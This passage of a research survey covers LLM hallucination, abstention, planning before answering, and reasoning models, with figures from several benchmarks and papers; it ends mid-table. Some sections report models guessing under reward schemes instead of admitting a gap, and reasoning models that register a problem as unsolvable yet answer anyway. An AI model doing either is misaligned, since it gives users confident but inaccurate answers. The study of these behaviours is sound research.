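An early estimate is useful because errors are hard to undo once the model has started making them. Itkin cites an experiment by Akarlar (2026) that swapped hidden states between correct and hallucinated continuations. Inserting a hallucinated state corrupted a correct continuation in 87.5% of cases, but inserting a correct state repaired a hallucinated one in only 33.3%. Itkin also cites Roy and colleagues (2026), who found that probes could flag hallucinations but that steering the model with them did not correct the answers. Using the signal to withhold an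 answer is less demanding, since the answer doesn't have to be corrected.

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku do show an internal signal that controls whether the model declines to answer. Suppressing the known-answer features turned the false answer about Karpathy into a refusal, but it also disrupted a correct answer about Michael Jordan. Making the model decline more readily could have both effects, and the researchers did not measure how often each would occur.

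### How often current models guess

Tests of finished models show how often they abstain, though not what leads them to do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions about areas such as law, health, business and software. The firm calls the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct the hallucination rate:

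hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. A separate net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts abstentions as zero.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |
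| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

The two GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other results. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% or so were partial answers and abstentions. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

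A model can therefore have a high rate but make few errors overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the benchmark, and it answers about one question in eight incorrectly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless. But that does not explain Google's low rates. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon, at its high setting, led all models on AA-Omniscience.

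The rate also depends on how readily a model guesses. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and estimates that chance correctly. It maximizes its expected net score by answering all of them, with 60 right and 40 wrong on average. All of its failures are then wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100% even though it estimated the risk perfectly. The difference between 4% and 59% may therefore reflect how the models were trained to guess as well as how well they can detect an error in advance.

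Guessing has become less common in at least one line of models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost right answers too. But GPT-6 Astra may also have learned more facts, which could have offset some right answers lost by declining. These figures come from an older set of questions than the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the higher figure does not show that the trend has reversed.

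Net scores have also risen. When the benchmark started in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on a version from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. Models at these settings can reason at length before they answer, so they may abstain because of what they wrote while reasoning and not because of a signal that was present when they finished reading the question.

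## Writing down the request or a plan before answering

Before answering, a model can write a plan that states the request, the content to cover, or both. Users can't read or correct the hidden states that carry their intent, but the plan puts some of that information into text. A program, another model or the user can then check the plan before the model uses it to write the answer.

### How errors pass through a plan

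For the list of explorers, the procedure has four steps:

1. Read the request for three explorers from Spain who circumnavigated the globe.
2. Write down its constraints: explorers, from Spain, around the globe, three names.
3. Draft a content plan, such as "Elcano, Urdaneta, Magellan", and check every name against every constraint. (Urdaneta was a Spanish navigator who returned from a later voyage.)
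4. Replace Magellan, who fails "from Spain", and write the answer from the corrected plan.

With x for the request, b for the plan and y for the answer, the probability that the model writes both is:

p(b, y | x) = p(b | x) × p(y | x, b)

Neither factor is a comparison with the request. The second only lets the answer draw on the plan, whether the plan is right or wrong. The comparison has to come from the check in step 3, and that check can catch only some errors:

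| Where the error enters | What the model writes | Does checking the plan against the constraints catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | "Sailed for Spain" instead of "from Spain" | No, because Magellan sailed for Spain |
| Content plan | Magellan, despite the constraint "from Spain" | Yes, if the checker has his birthplace |
| Answer | Magellan, although the plan doesn't name him | No, because the error comes after the check |

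A misread constraint is the hardest error to notice, because every later step can work correctly and still produce the wrong list. Correcting the list can also cause an error. If the checker deletes Magellan and no step adds a replacement, the list has only two names.

Recent prompts spell out these steps in detail. One in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs a model to list the explicit and implicit constraints and to separate word counts and formatting rules, which a program can check, from requirements about meaning. If two constraints interfere, another prompt calls for a compromise of at most two sentences and forbids new constraints. The model still has to guess what the user would give up. A prompt in *ImpRIF* (2026) has the model restate the problem, reason through the constraints, lay out a plan and validate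 the result. In the paper's example, this made the reasoning more organised, but the model still needed several attempts to uncover hidden requirements. These prompts are more specific than the general reminder about the sender's wishes that backfired in Kwon's experiment.

### Restating the question

In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rephrase and expand each question before answering it in the same reply. One example question is whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and August has 31. Rephrasing the question can settle its meaning before the model answers yes or no.

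Average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%, but the gains were very uneven:

| Task | Direct answer | Restatement, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58% | 84% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21% | 87% |
| Track whether a coin is still heads up | 75% | 99% |
| Commonsense questions | 84% | 85% |

The result for months fits the explanation that restating removes ambiguity. But the largest gain was on joining the last letters of names such as "Mia Mariana Marcos Xavier", a request with only one sensible reading. Here the longer reply probably helped by giving the model more tokens to work out the answer. The ten-task comparison has no control that adds other text of the same length.

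Another experiment by Deng and colleagues supports this explanation. They prompted GPT-4 with worked examples that joined the first letters of the names instead of the last. It scored 78% on four names after one misleading example and 52% after four misleading examples, compared with 21% when it answered directly. Writing out steps therefore helped even when the examples demonstrated the wrong operation. Adding a restatement to the four misleading examples raised the score to 95%.

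The content of the restatement matters too. Deng and colleagues gave a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, the original questions with a restatement written by either Vicuna or GPT-4. Vicuna's accuracy was about 4 to 5 percentage points higher with GPT-4's restatements than with its own on each of five tasks, for example 38% rather than 33% on questions about dates. Vicuna had a restatement in both conditions, so having one cannot explain the difference. But GPT-4 was also told to expand the question, and its restatements may have contained part of the solution.

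Rewording a question can also introduce errors. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that accuracy varied by an average of 74.7 percentage points across valid phrasings of the same problems. Models lost correct answers to rewording more often than they gained new ones. *Self-Harmony* (2025) found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters is more likely to change a question's meaning when paraphrasing it than one with 14 billion. These are good reasons to keep the original question next to the restatement, as Deng and colleagues did with Vicuna. The model can then still read "from Spain" if the restatement changes it to "sailing for Spain".

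### Content plans for summaries

Summarization allows a cleaner test of content plans, because a program can compare the plan with the source document. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to list the names, dates and numbers they would use in a summary before writing it. In one version, a program then deleted every entry that did not appear in the article, and the model wrote its summary from the shortened plan.

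The hardest test used news articles whose human-written summaries contained names, dates or numbers missing from the article. The table shows how many of those in the models' summaries did appear in the article:

| Training examples | No plan | Plan | Plan with unsupported entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 36% | 75% |
| Only those whose summaries used entries from the article | 50% | 49% | 83% |

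The plan alone made almost no difference, and Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that planning "does not ensure faithfulness". The model learned from its training examples to plan unsupported details as well as to write them. Cleaner training examples helped whether or not the model planned first, and deleting unsupported entries helped most.

This measure favours the check, because it counts exactly what the program deletes. Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, deletion raised the average from 3.31 to 3.53 with all the training examples and from 3.55 to 3.85 with the cleaner ones. For articles whose reference summaries contained no outside names or numbers, the human ratings did not differ significantly between any of the systems.

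In one example, about the footballer Luke Leahy, the model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and the program deleted "Liam" and "two". The model then wrote that Walsall had signed Leahy "on a free transfer". The program had removed the wrong first name, but also the length of the contract, which was two years according to the reference summary. The free transfer was a new detail, which the program could not check because it only checks names, dates and numbers.

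In a follow-up, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, used pairs of questions and answers as plans. A plan for a text about the Shelby Mustang, for example, included "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford". They compared several ways of planning in models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of sentences that a separate model judged to follow from the source:

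| Method | Answers to search questions | Wikipedia introductions | Summaries of TV episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 83% | 56% | 8% |
| Plan and text in separate stages | 61% | 50% | 1% |
| Whole plan and text in one pass | 84% | 61% | 9% |
| Plan and text one sentence at a time | 85% | 64% | 21% |
| One sentence at a time, unsupported pairs deleted | 86% | 67% | 24% |
| One sentence at a time, one pair per sentence, nothing deleted | 86% | 65% | 25% |

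Planning in a separate stage gave worse results than not planning. Narayan and colleagues explain that the first stage produced poor plans and the second built on them. The errors carried over even though the second stage had access to the source documents as well as the plan.

Planning one sentence at a time improved faithfulness even without a check, which the earlier lists of names did not do. Limiting each sentence to a single pair (last row) worked about as well as deleting unsupported pairs, so some of the gain probably comes from making simpler claims. The planned texts were not more informative, as measured by how well they answered questions drawn from the reference summary. The model scored 39, 23 and 8 out of 100 on the three collections without a plan, and 36, 19 and 8 when it planned one sentence at a time. The paper nevertheless concludes that planning makes text "inherently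 more informative".

A plan can also be faithful to its sources and still miss the request. In one test, the question was how an Old English Bulldog differs from an English Bulldog. The plan included a question about which breed was "no longer extinct", and the answer garbled the same point. After a user corrected the plan to "now extinct", the answer correctly called the Old English Bulldog extinct and added that people had bred it for fighting. But the answer never mentioned the English Bulldog, and nobody had checked that the plan covered both breeds.

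Later work made such plans easier to use. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) is a web application that lets users inspect and change the question-answer pairs behind a summary. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) uses plans that contain only questions, so a plan can't pass on a wrong answer, though it may still include the wrong questions.

### Turning requests into checked requirements

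Islam and Calheiros (2026), in *Intent Engine*, apply the procedure to the requests themselves. Their users want to run a piece of software on one of several machines and describe the machine they need, for instance "the node with the lowest memory utilization". Intent Engine turns the description into a list of requirements that other software can use to choose a machine:

1. A language model extracts the requirements and writes them in a fixed format, which allows nine kinds, such as location, memory and bandwidth.
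2. An ordinary program rejects unsupported or contradictory requirements.
3. For requirements such as "lowest", the system retrieves current measurements from the machines, and the language model fills in the value.
4. A final check covers the format, the units and the values.

To find contradictions, the program keeps a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each quantity. L starts at minus infinity and U at plus infinity. Each requirement with a value v narrows the range:

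"at least v": L becomes max(L, v)

"at most v": U becomes min(U, v)

If L exceeds U, no machine can qualify and the program rejects the request. For example, a request for memory use of at least 60% and at most 40% gives L = 60 and U = 40, so the program rejects it.

This check compares the requirements with one another and with the permitted format, but not with the user's words. If the language model leaves out "in the cloud", the remaining list is still consistent and passes. The program also applies a built-in interpretation when one requirement names the cloud and another names the edge (machines close to the user). It records "both" instead of reporting a conflict.

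Islam and Calheiros tested the system on 716 requests, of which 195 were deliberately ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported. Their hallucination score adds up the shares of responses with each of three kinds of error, so its maximum is 3. With GPT-4.1 mini as the language model, the results were:

| Method | Unsupported requirement | Wrong or missing value | Broken format | Total score |
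|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Instructions and examples | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.41 |
| Instructions, examples and written reasoning | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| Intent Engine | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

The headline reduction of 85% is relative to instructions alone, and it drops to 78% relative to the best of the other prompts. Examples were enough to remove almost all format errors, so those don't require a separate check. Wrong or missing values make up 86% of Intent Engine's remaining score. A list can have the right format and the right kind of requirement but still contain the wrong number.

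Intent Engine improved results with other models too. With GPT-4.1 mini, the F1 score for exactly matching the correct requirements rose from 0.76 with the best prompt to 0.94 with Intent Engine. It rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.78 to 0.90 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. A parser with fixed rules and no language model scored 0.67, twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini with instructions alone.

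These comparisons change several things at once. Intent Engine splits the task into steps, checks the result and retrieves only the relevant measurements, whereas the other prompts contained the measurements for every machine. Islam and Calheiros also ran the system without retrieval. The F1 score for requirements such as "highest" or "lowest" then necessarily fell to zero, because the system no longer had the measurements. With retrieval, it was only 0.62 to 0.71. They did not remove the contradiction check on its own, so its share of the gain is unknown. The best sign that the check helps is that Intent Engine correctly rejected 192 of the 195 invalid requests, while prompts with examples often produced requirements for contradictory ones.

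Islam and Calheiros tested how errors in the requirements affect the choice of machine. They passed the requirements from 399 requests, each of which had a suitable machine, to a program that picks one. The failure rate was 31% with the best prompt and 2% with Intent Engine. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the cases where faulty requirements matched no machine. The program chose an unsuitable machine in 1.5% of cases with the best prompt and 1.3% with Intent Engine, a difference of about one request. Most failures were therefore ones a user could notice and correct. A user would get no such warning from a faulty plan for the explorers, because the model can always write another name.

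### Stating the purpose of each paragraph and citation

*Improving Attributed Long-Form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (Zhao, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent" to mean the writer's purpose, not the user's. Its prompt has a model write a short tag before each paragraph of a scientific report, naming one of eight purposes, such as definition or comparison, and giving a reason. A report on explorers might have the tag "Definition: explain who counts as being from Spain". The model also gives each citation one of six purposes, such as background or comparison.

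The citation tag comes after the sentence that needs support and before the citation itself, so it can influence which source the model cites but not the claim in that sentence.

A model judge graded answers to 100 research questions. The tags mainly improved the citations:

| Model | Key points covered | Paragraphs on topic | Citations that support their claim | Claims with adequate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
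| o3 | 91.4 → 90.7 | 96.5 → 96.6 | 89.4 → 89.9 | 63.4 → 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6 → 82.6 | 94.1 → 94.5 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 82.4 → 86.1 |
| Claude Opus | 84.3 → 85.5 | 87.9 → 89.3 | 89.6 → 95.1 | 79.6 → 86.0 |

The first two measures, which are closest to what the user asked for, barely changed, but they were already high and had limited room to improve. On another set of 50 questions, which the models answered without sources and with paragraph tags only, coverage of key points rose by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The tags may also help somewhat with content, then.

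They can also make citations worse. When the models wrote reviews of earlier research for 63 papers, o3's overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.2, and the share of its citations that supported their claims fell from 39% to 27%. With paragraph tags alone, its overall score rose to 49.3. Zhao and colleagues examined 20 of o3's claims and found that nearly 60% included information that came from the model's memory, not the supplied excerpts. Stating why a source is relevant does not ensure that the source supports the claim.

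Zhao and colleagues tested whether any extra writing would help by comparing the tags with two general prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 88.1 with no addition, 89.7 with both kinds of tag, 81.3 when told to reason step by step and 77.6 with a method that alternates reasoning and actions, so more text alone was evidently not enough to raise the score. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison may mix two sets of questions. The paper describes these as results on its development questions, but the first two scores are identical to those on the separate test questions.

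They also trained three small models on reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models trained on reports that Gemini wrote with tags averaged 87.1, or 86.7 if the researchers removed the tags before training. Models trained on ordinary reports averaged 83.7. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the small models seeing tags in training. Gemini may have written better reports when it used tags. But the researchers also asked both groups trained on those reports to write tags during the test, which could explain part of their lead.

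In a user study, 20 people read 71 reports on questions they had chosen themselves. Those who saw the tags rated the display 4.47 out of 5 on average for helping them decide whether to read a paragraph, compared with 3.84 for those who saw an ordinary version. For helping them know what they would learn from a cited paper, the averages were 4.46 and 3.62. The study shows that the tags help readers find their way around a report. These ratings did not cover whether the reports answered the participants' questions, which the participants were ideally placed to judge.

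### Plans in hidden states

Some researchers train a model to form a plan without writing it in words. In Semformer, which Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, describe, the model reads a few special planning tokens between the prompt and the answer. During training, a second network compresses the coming text into a short list of vectors, z₁ to zₖ. The model has to predict these vectors from its hidden states at the planning tokens, h₁ to hₖ. The training penalty has three parts:

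total penalty = next-token error + reconstruction error + α × Σ ‖zᵢ − f(hᵢ)‖²

The reconstruction error measures how well the second network can rebuild the text from the compressed vectors, which forces the vectors to contain useful information. The last part is the squared distance between those vectors and the model's predictions, where f is a simple learned conversion and α sets how much this part counts. After training, the model no longer needs the second network.

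Unlike most of the studies of written plans, this one includes a control for extra tokens. One version of the model had the same number of added tokens but did not have to predict the compressed text:

| Training method | Correct paths through a network | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on passages that need distant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Extra tokens only | 5% | 35.9 | 43.3 |
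| Semformer | 100% | 35.6 | 38.8 |

In the path task, the model had to find the one correct route among 20 branches, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Extra tokens did not help, but the model solved the task once it learned to predict the answer in advance. The skill was narrow, and accuracy fell to 60% with 21 branches and 3% with 25.

On Wikipedia text, the extra tokens alone produced most of the gain. Yin and colleagues also tested the trained Semformer without its planning tokens. Perplexity stayed at 35.6 on Wikipedia and rose only to 39.5 on the other passages. The training had improved the network in general, and forming a plan while generating text added little. The models in these language tests had only 125 million parameters.

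None of these tests measures user intent. Semformer learns to predict the text that follows in its training data, so if that text answers the wrong question, a good plan will predict the wrong answer. Yin and colleagues report that its summaries overlap slightly more with human-written ones, but they do not count false statements or missed requirements. A hidden plan is also harder to correct than a written one, because a user cannot look through a list of vectors and delete an unwanted item such as Magellan.

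In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) grouped sentences by meaning and trained a planner to predict which groups the next sentences would belong to. A small GPT-2 model then used several of these predictions as it wrote. Planning ten sentences ahead, with ten predictions at a time, gave a lower perplexity (25.32) than an earlier planner that planned one sentence ahead (25.54).

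Mai and colleagues also measured how much the structure of the generated articles differed from that of the originals, and found no clear trend. The variant with the closest match had a distance of 4.30 but a worse perplexity (25.78), while the planner with the lowest perplexity had a distance of 4.45. They consider the structure measure noisy. They could establish an improvement only in next-token prediction, and the experiment included no user requests, so it did not test whether the text followed them.

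## Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text before its answer. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Unlike a fixed-format plan, the working text can go in any direction, so the model can restate the request, try a candidate answer, find a gap and start again.

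Asked for a list of explorers from Spain, a reasoning model could write down Magellan, add that he came from Portugal, and replace him with Elcano before the answer begins. A model that answers directly can't remove a name once it has written it. But nothing in the procedure forces a reasoning model to check whether Magellan came from Spain, or to leave him out if he didn't.

### What the training reward checks

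A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem. According to Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training then turns the reward rᵢ of each attempt into an advantage:

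Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of four attempts are right, one is wrong and one ends with "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so μ and σ are both 0.5 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as the wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all four get the same reward, so training still doesn't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

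Such a reward reflects user intent only as far as the reference answer does. If the grader accepts only Spanish explorers, the model gets no reward for naming Magellan, who was Portuguese. A requirement that the grader doesn't test, such as suitability for eight-year-olds, has no effect on the reward. The reward also doesn't depend on the working text, so a model can get it with a faulty check or no check.

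*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions that a program can check, made abstention worse. This suggests that a reward for correct answers can itself teach a model to abstain less.

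### Ten small models and 716 requests

The broadest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* by Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026). They tested ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on the 716 requests that Islam and Calheiros had used to test Intent Engine, in which a model turns a description of a machine into a list of requirements. They tested the models with and without three worked examples, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, so the results apply to reasoning that the models were instructed to do.

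Ahmed and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if any requirement or value in it had no support in the request or the machine data. For example, when a user asked for processor use below 40%, Qwen3.5-9B added a requirement that the machine be at the edge of the network. Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate for all ten models when they were given no examples, and for nine of the ten when they were given examples. With both examples and reasoning, the best model, Gemma-4-E4B, hallucinated in 0.8% of its responses.

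Part of this improvement comes from rejecting more requests, because an empty list can't contain a hallucination. Rejection was the right response to the 195 invalid requests, and the best configuration rejected 191 of them. But reasoning also led some models to reject up to 6.9% of valid requests. Without reasoning, no model rejected any valid requests.

The F1 scores for exactly matching the correct requirements, which cover only the valid requests, show which models benefited. These are six of the ten:

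| Model | No examples | No examples, reasoning | Examples | Examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The models with mid-range performance gained the most from reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B had little left to gain, and it often skipped the reasoning when it had examples to copy. The two weakest models gained little or got worse. Gemma-4-E4B's score of 0.94 matches that of Intent Engine, which used a larger model and a separate checking program. Reasoning multiplied the energy used per request by 3.5 to 7.1.

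The models also missed some contradictions when they reasoned first. Twelve requests were for a machine that was both at the edge and in the cloud, and no model rejected more than ten of them under any prompt. When Ahmed and colleagues rewrote the requests in more natural language, as an operator in a hurry might, with background sentences, lists and typing errors, the rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

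Reasoning also helps models find errors in existing text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models located and corrected false statements more accurately with reasoning, because they checked details such as dates, affiliations and places one by one. On a second set of texts, reasoning made the models less likely to answer "uncertain".

### Simple rules about form

Many of the constraints users set take little thought but must be followed exactly. IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, contains rules that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering these prompts. Accuracy fell for 12 of the 13 models in their main results, with the largest drop in Llama-3-8B, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

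Scores fell much less for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. The large losses therefore come mainly from asking ordinary models to reason, and are weaker evidence about reasoning models.

Li and colleagues examined the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid formatting for a program, and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and did not keep to a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

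They also measured how much the model attended to the words stating the constraints while it wrote the answer. Attention to those words usually dropped after reasoning, and dropped more when reasoning caused a failure. Some drop is unavoidable, because a token's attention weights add up to 1 across all earlier tokens, and a long reasoning text takes up part of that total. The larger drop in failed cases suggests that attention matters, but none of the remedies they tried raises it directly, so the cause remains uncertain.

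Apart from a separate review pass, the researchers' most reliable remedy was a classifier that predicts whether reasoning will help with a given prompt and turns it off when it won't. It raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, but 10 of the 13 models still scored lower with the classifier than with no reasoning. The comparison is inexact because the researchers trained the classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

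Senthil Kumar (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* by switching the built-in reasoning of the same models on and off. In five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts answered in full by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, the share stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points. Between 10% and 24% of prompts switched between success and failure, but changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages.

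The type of constraint explains much of this. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points for constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and lowered it by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models is partly a product of the grouping. The four Hunyuan models, which provide an independent test, all showed the same pattern, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points for the first group and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 points for the second.

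Longer answers account for part of the loss, because every extra sentence is another chance to write a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank to about 2 points.

Senthil Kumar also used a search model to score how closely the reasoning text related to each constraint. For constraints on counting and coordination, the score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). The score was highest on average in cases where the model followed the constraint without reasoning but broke it with reasoning. In these cases, the model apparently wrote about the constraint and then broke it. But the score measures whether the text is about the constraint, not whether it applies the constraint correctly, so the model may sometimes have checked its output incorrectly rather than ignored a correct check.

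### Questions that lack a premise

When a request leaves out something essential, a reasoning model has plenty of room to notice. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that they had become unsolvable. They then recorded how often models pointed out the gap:

| Model | Pointed out the gap | Average length in tokens | Length on the complete problems |
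|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44% | 219 | 246 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 2,302 | 519 |
| s1.1-32B, another reasoning version | 16% | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | 838 | 348 |

The three Qwen2.5 models are the best comparison because they share an origin. Both reasoning versions wrote at least ten times as much as the ordinary one and pointed out the missing information far less often. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 worked for several minutes and answered 2. But o1 did better than every ordinary model in the test, so training a model to reason does not necessarily cause this failure.

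AbstentionBench extends the result beyond mathematics. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the user hasn't said what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. For o1, the effect of more reasoning was mixed.

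The text models wrote while reasoning often contained doubts that their answers left out. Kwon similarly found that a model can register what a sender wants and still reply with something else, but here the models wrote the information out in words. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this.

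Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their working text to identify what information was missing from a question. Much of the rest was further attempts at a solution, even though the researchers had told the models that information might be missing and to stop if it was. In a small comparison study, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and correctly abstained more often than any of the reasoning models.

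Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, first trained two reasoning models on problems with missing premises, using ordinary reinforcement learning. Abstention rose from 21% to 64% in a Qwen3 model and from 19% to 53% in a smaller DeepSeek model. To measure detection separately from abstention, they had a language model judge read the reasoning each model wrote. After the training, the judge found that the Qwen3 model detected the missing premise in 78% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 65%.

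Gu and colleagues emphasize the difference between the two rates. Assuming the models abstained only after noticing a gap, the Qwen3 model noticed it but answered anyway in 14% of cases, and the DeepSeek model in 12%. But the Qwen3 model failed to notice the gap in 22% of cases, and the DeepSeek model in 35%, so most of the remaining failures were failures to notice. Making the models act on what they noticed would not fix those.

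### Rewarding a model for stopping

Gu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop and say so. It earns a reward when its behaviour matches its verdict, plus a further reward for handling the question correctly:

| | The model abstains | The model answers correctly | The model answers wrongly |
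|---|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | 1 | – | 0 |
| The question is complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows when it pays to abstain. Let u be the probability that information is missing and c the chance of a right answer if the question is complete. Ignoring a small bonus for length, the expected rewards are:

abstaining: u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

answering: (1 − u) × c

Abstaining is better when u, the probability of a gap, is greater than (1 + c) / (2 + c), where c is the model's chance of solving the complete version. A model that is sure to solve the complete version should abstain when u is above two thirds, and a model with a 50% chance should abstain when u is above 60%.

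After this training, the models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they had noticed a gap, but that figure excludes the gaps they missed. An unnecessary refusal also earns a lower reward than a false answer, which makes sense for homework problems but less so for medical advice, the use Gu and colleagues have in mind.

Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the reward for correct behaviour and added a penalty for reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether anything is missing from the question. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still solve complete problems. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to questions with other kinds of missing information.

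*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) varies the reward, c, that the model gets for writing "I don't know" and states its value in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below c. A developer could then ask for more caution without retraining the model. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) favors asking the user a question, or giving an answer that states what it depends on, over a plain refusal. For the dog, a useful reply would tell the user to multiply its weight in kilograms by 5 milligrams.

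Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more often and caused few extra refusals of answerable questions. OpenAI's results for gpt-5-thinking suggest that rewarding large commercial models for admitting gaps also helps, though less on questions unlike the training tasks.

### Reasoning settings in 2026 models

Many of these failures come from models that developers have since replaced. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested models from spring 2026 in three settings where a program knows the truth: small grid worlds, chess positions and records of software work in a terminal. The table shows how the share of false answers changed when they switched reasoning on:

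| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
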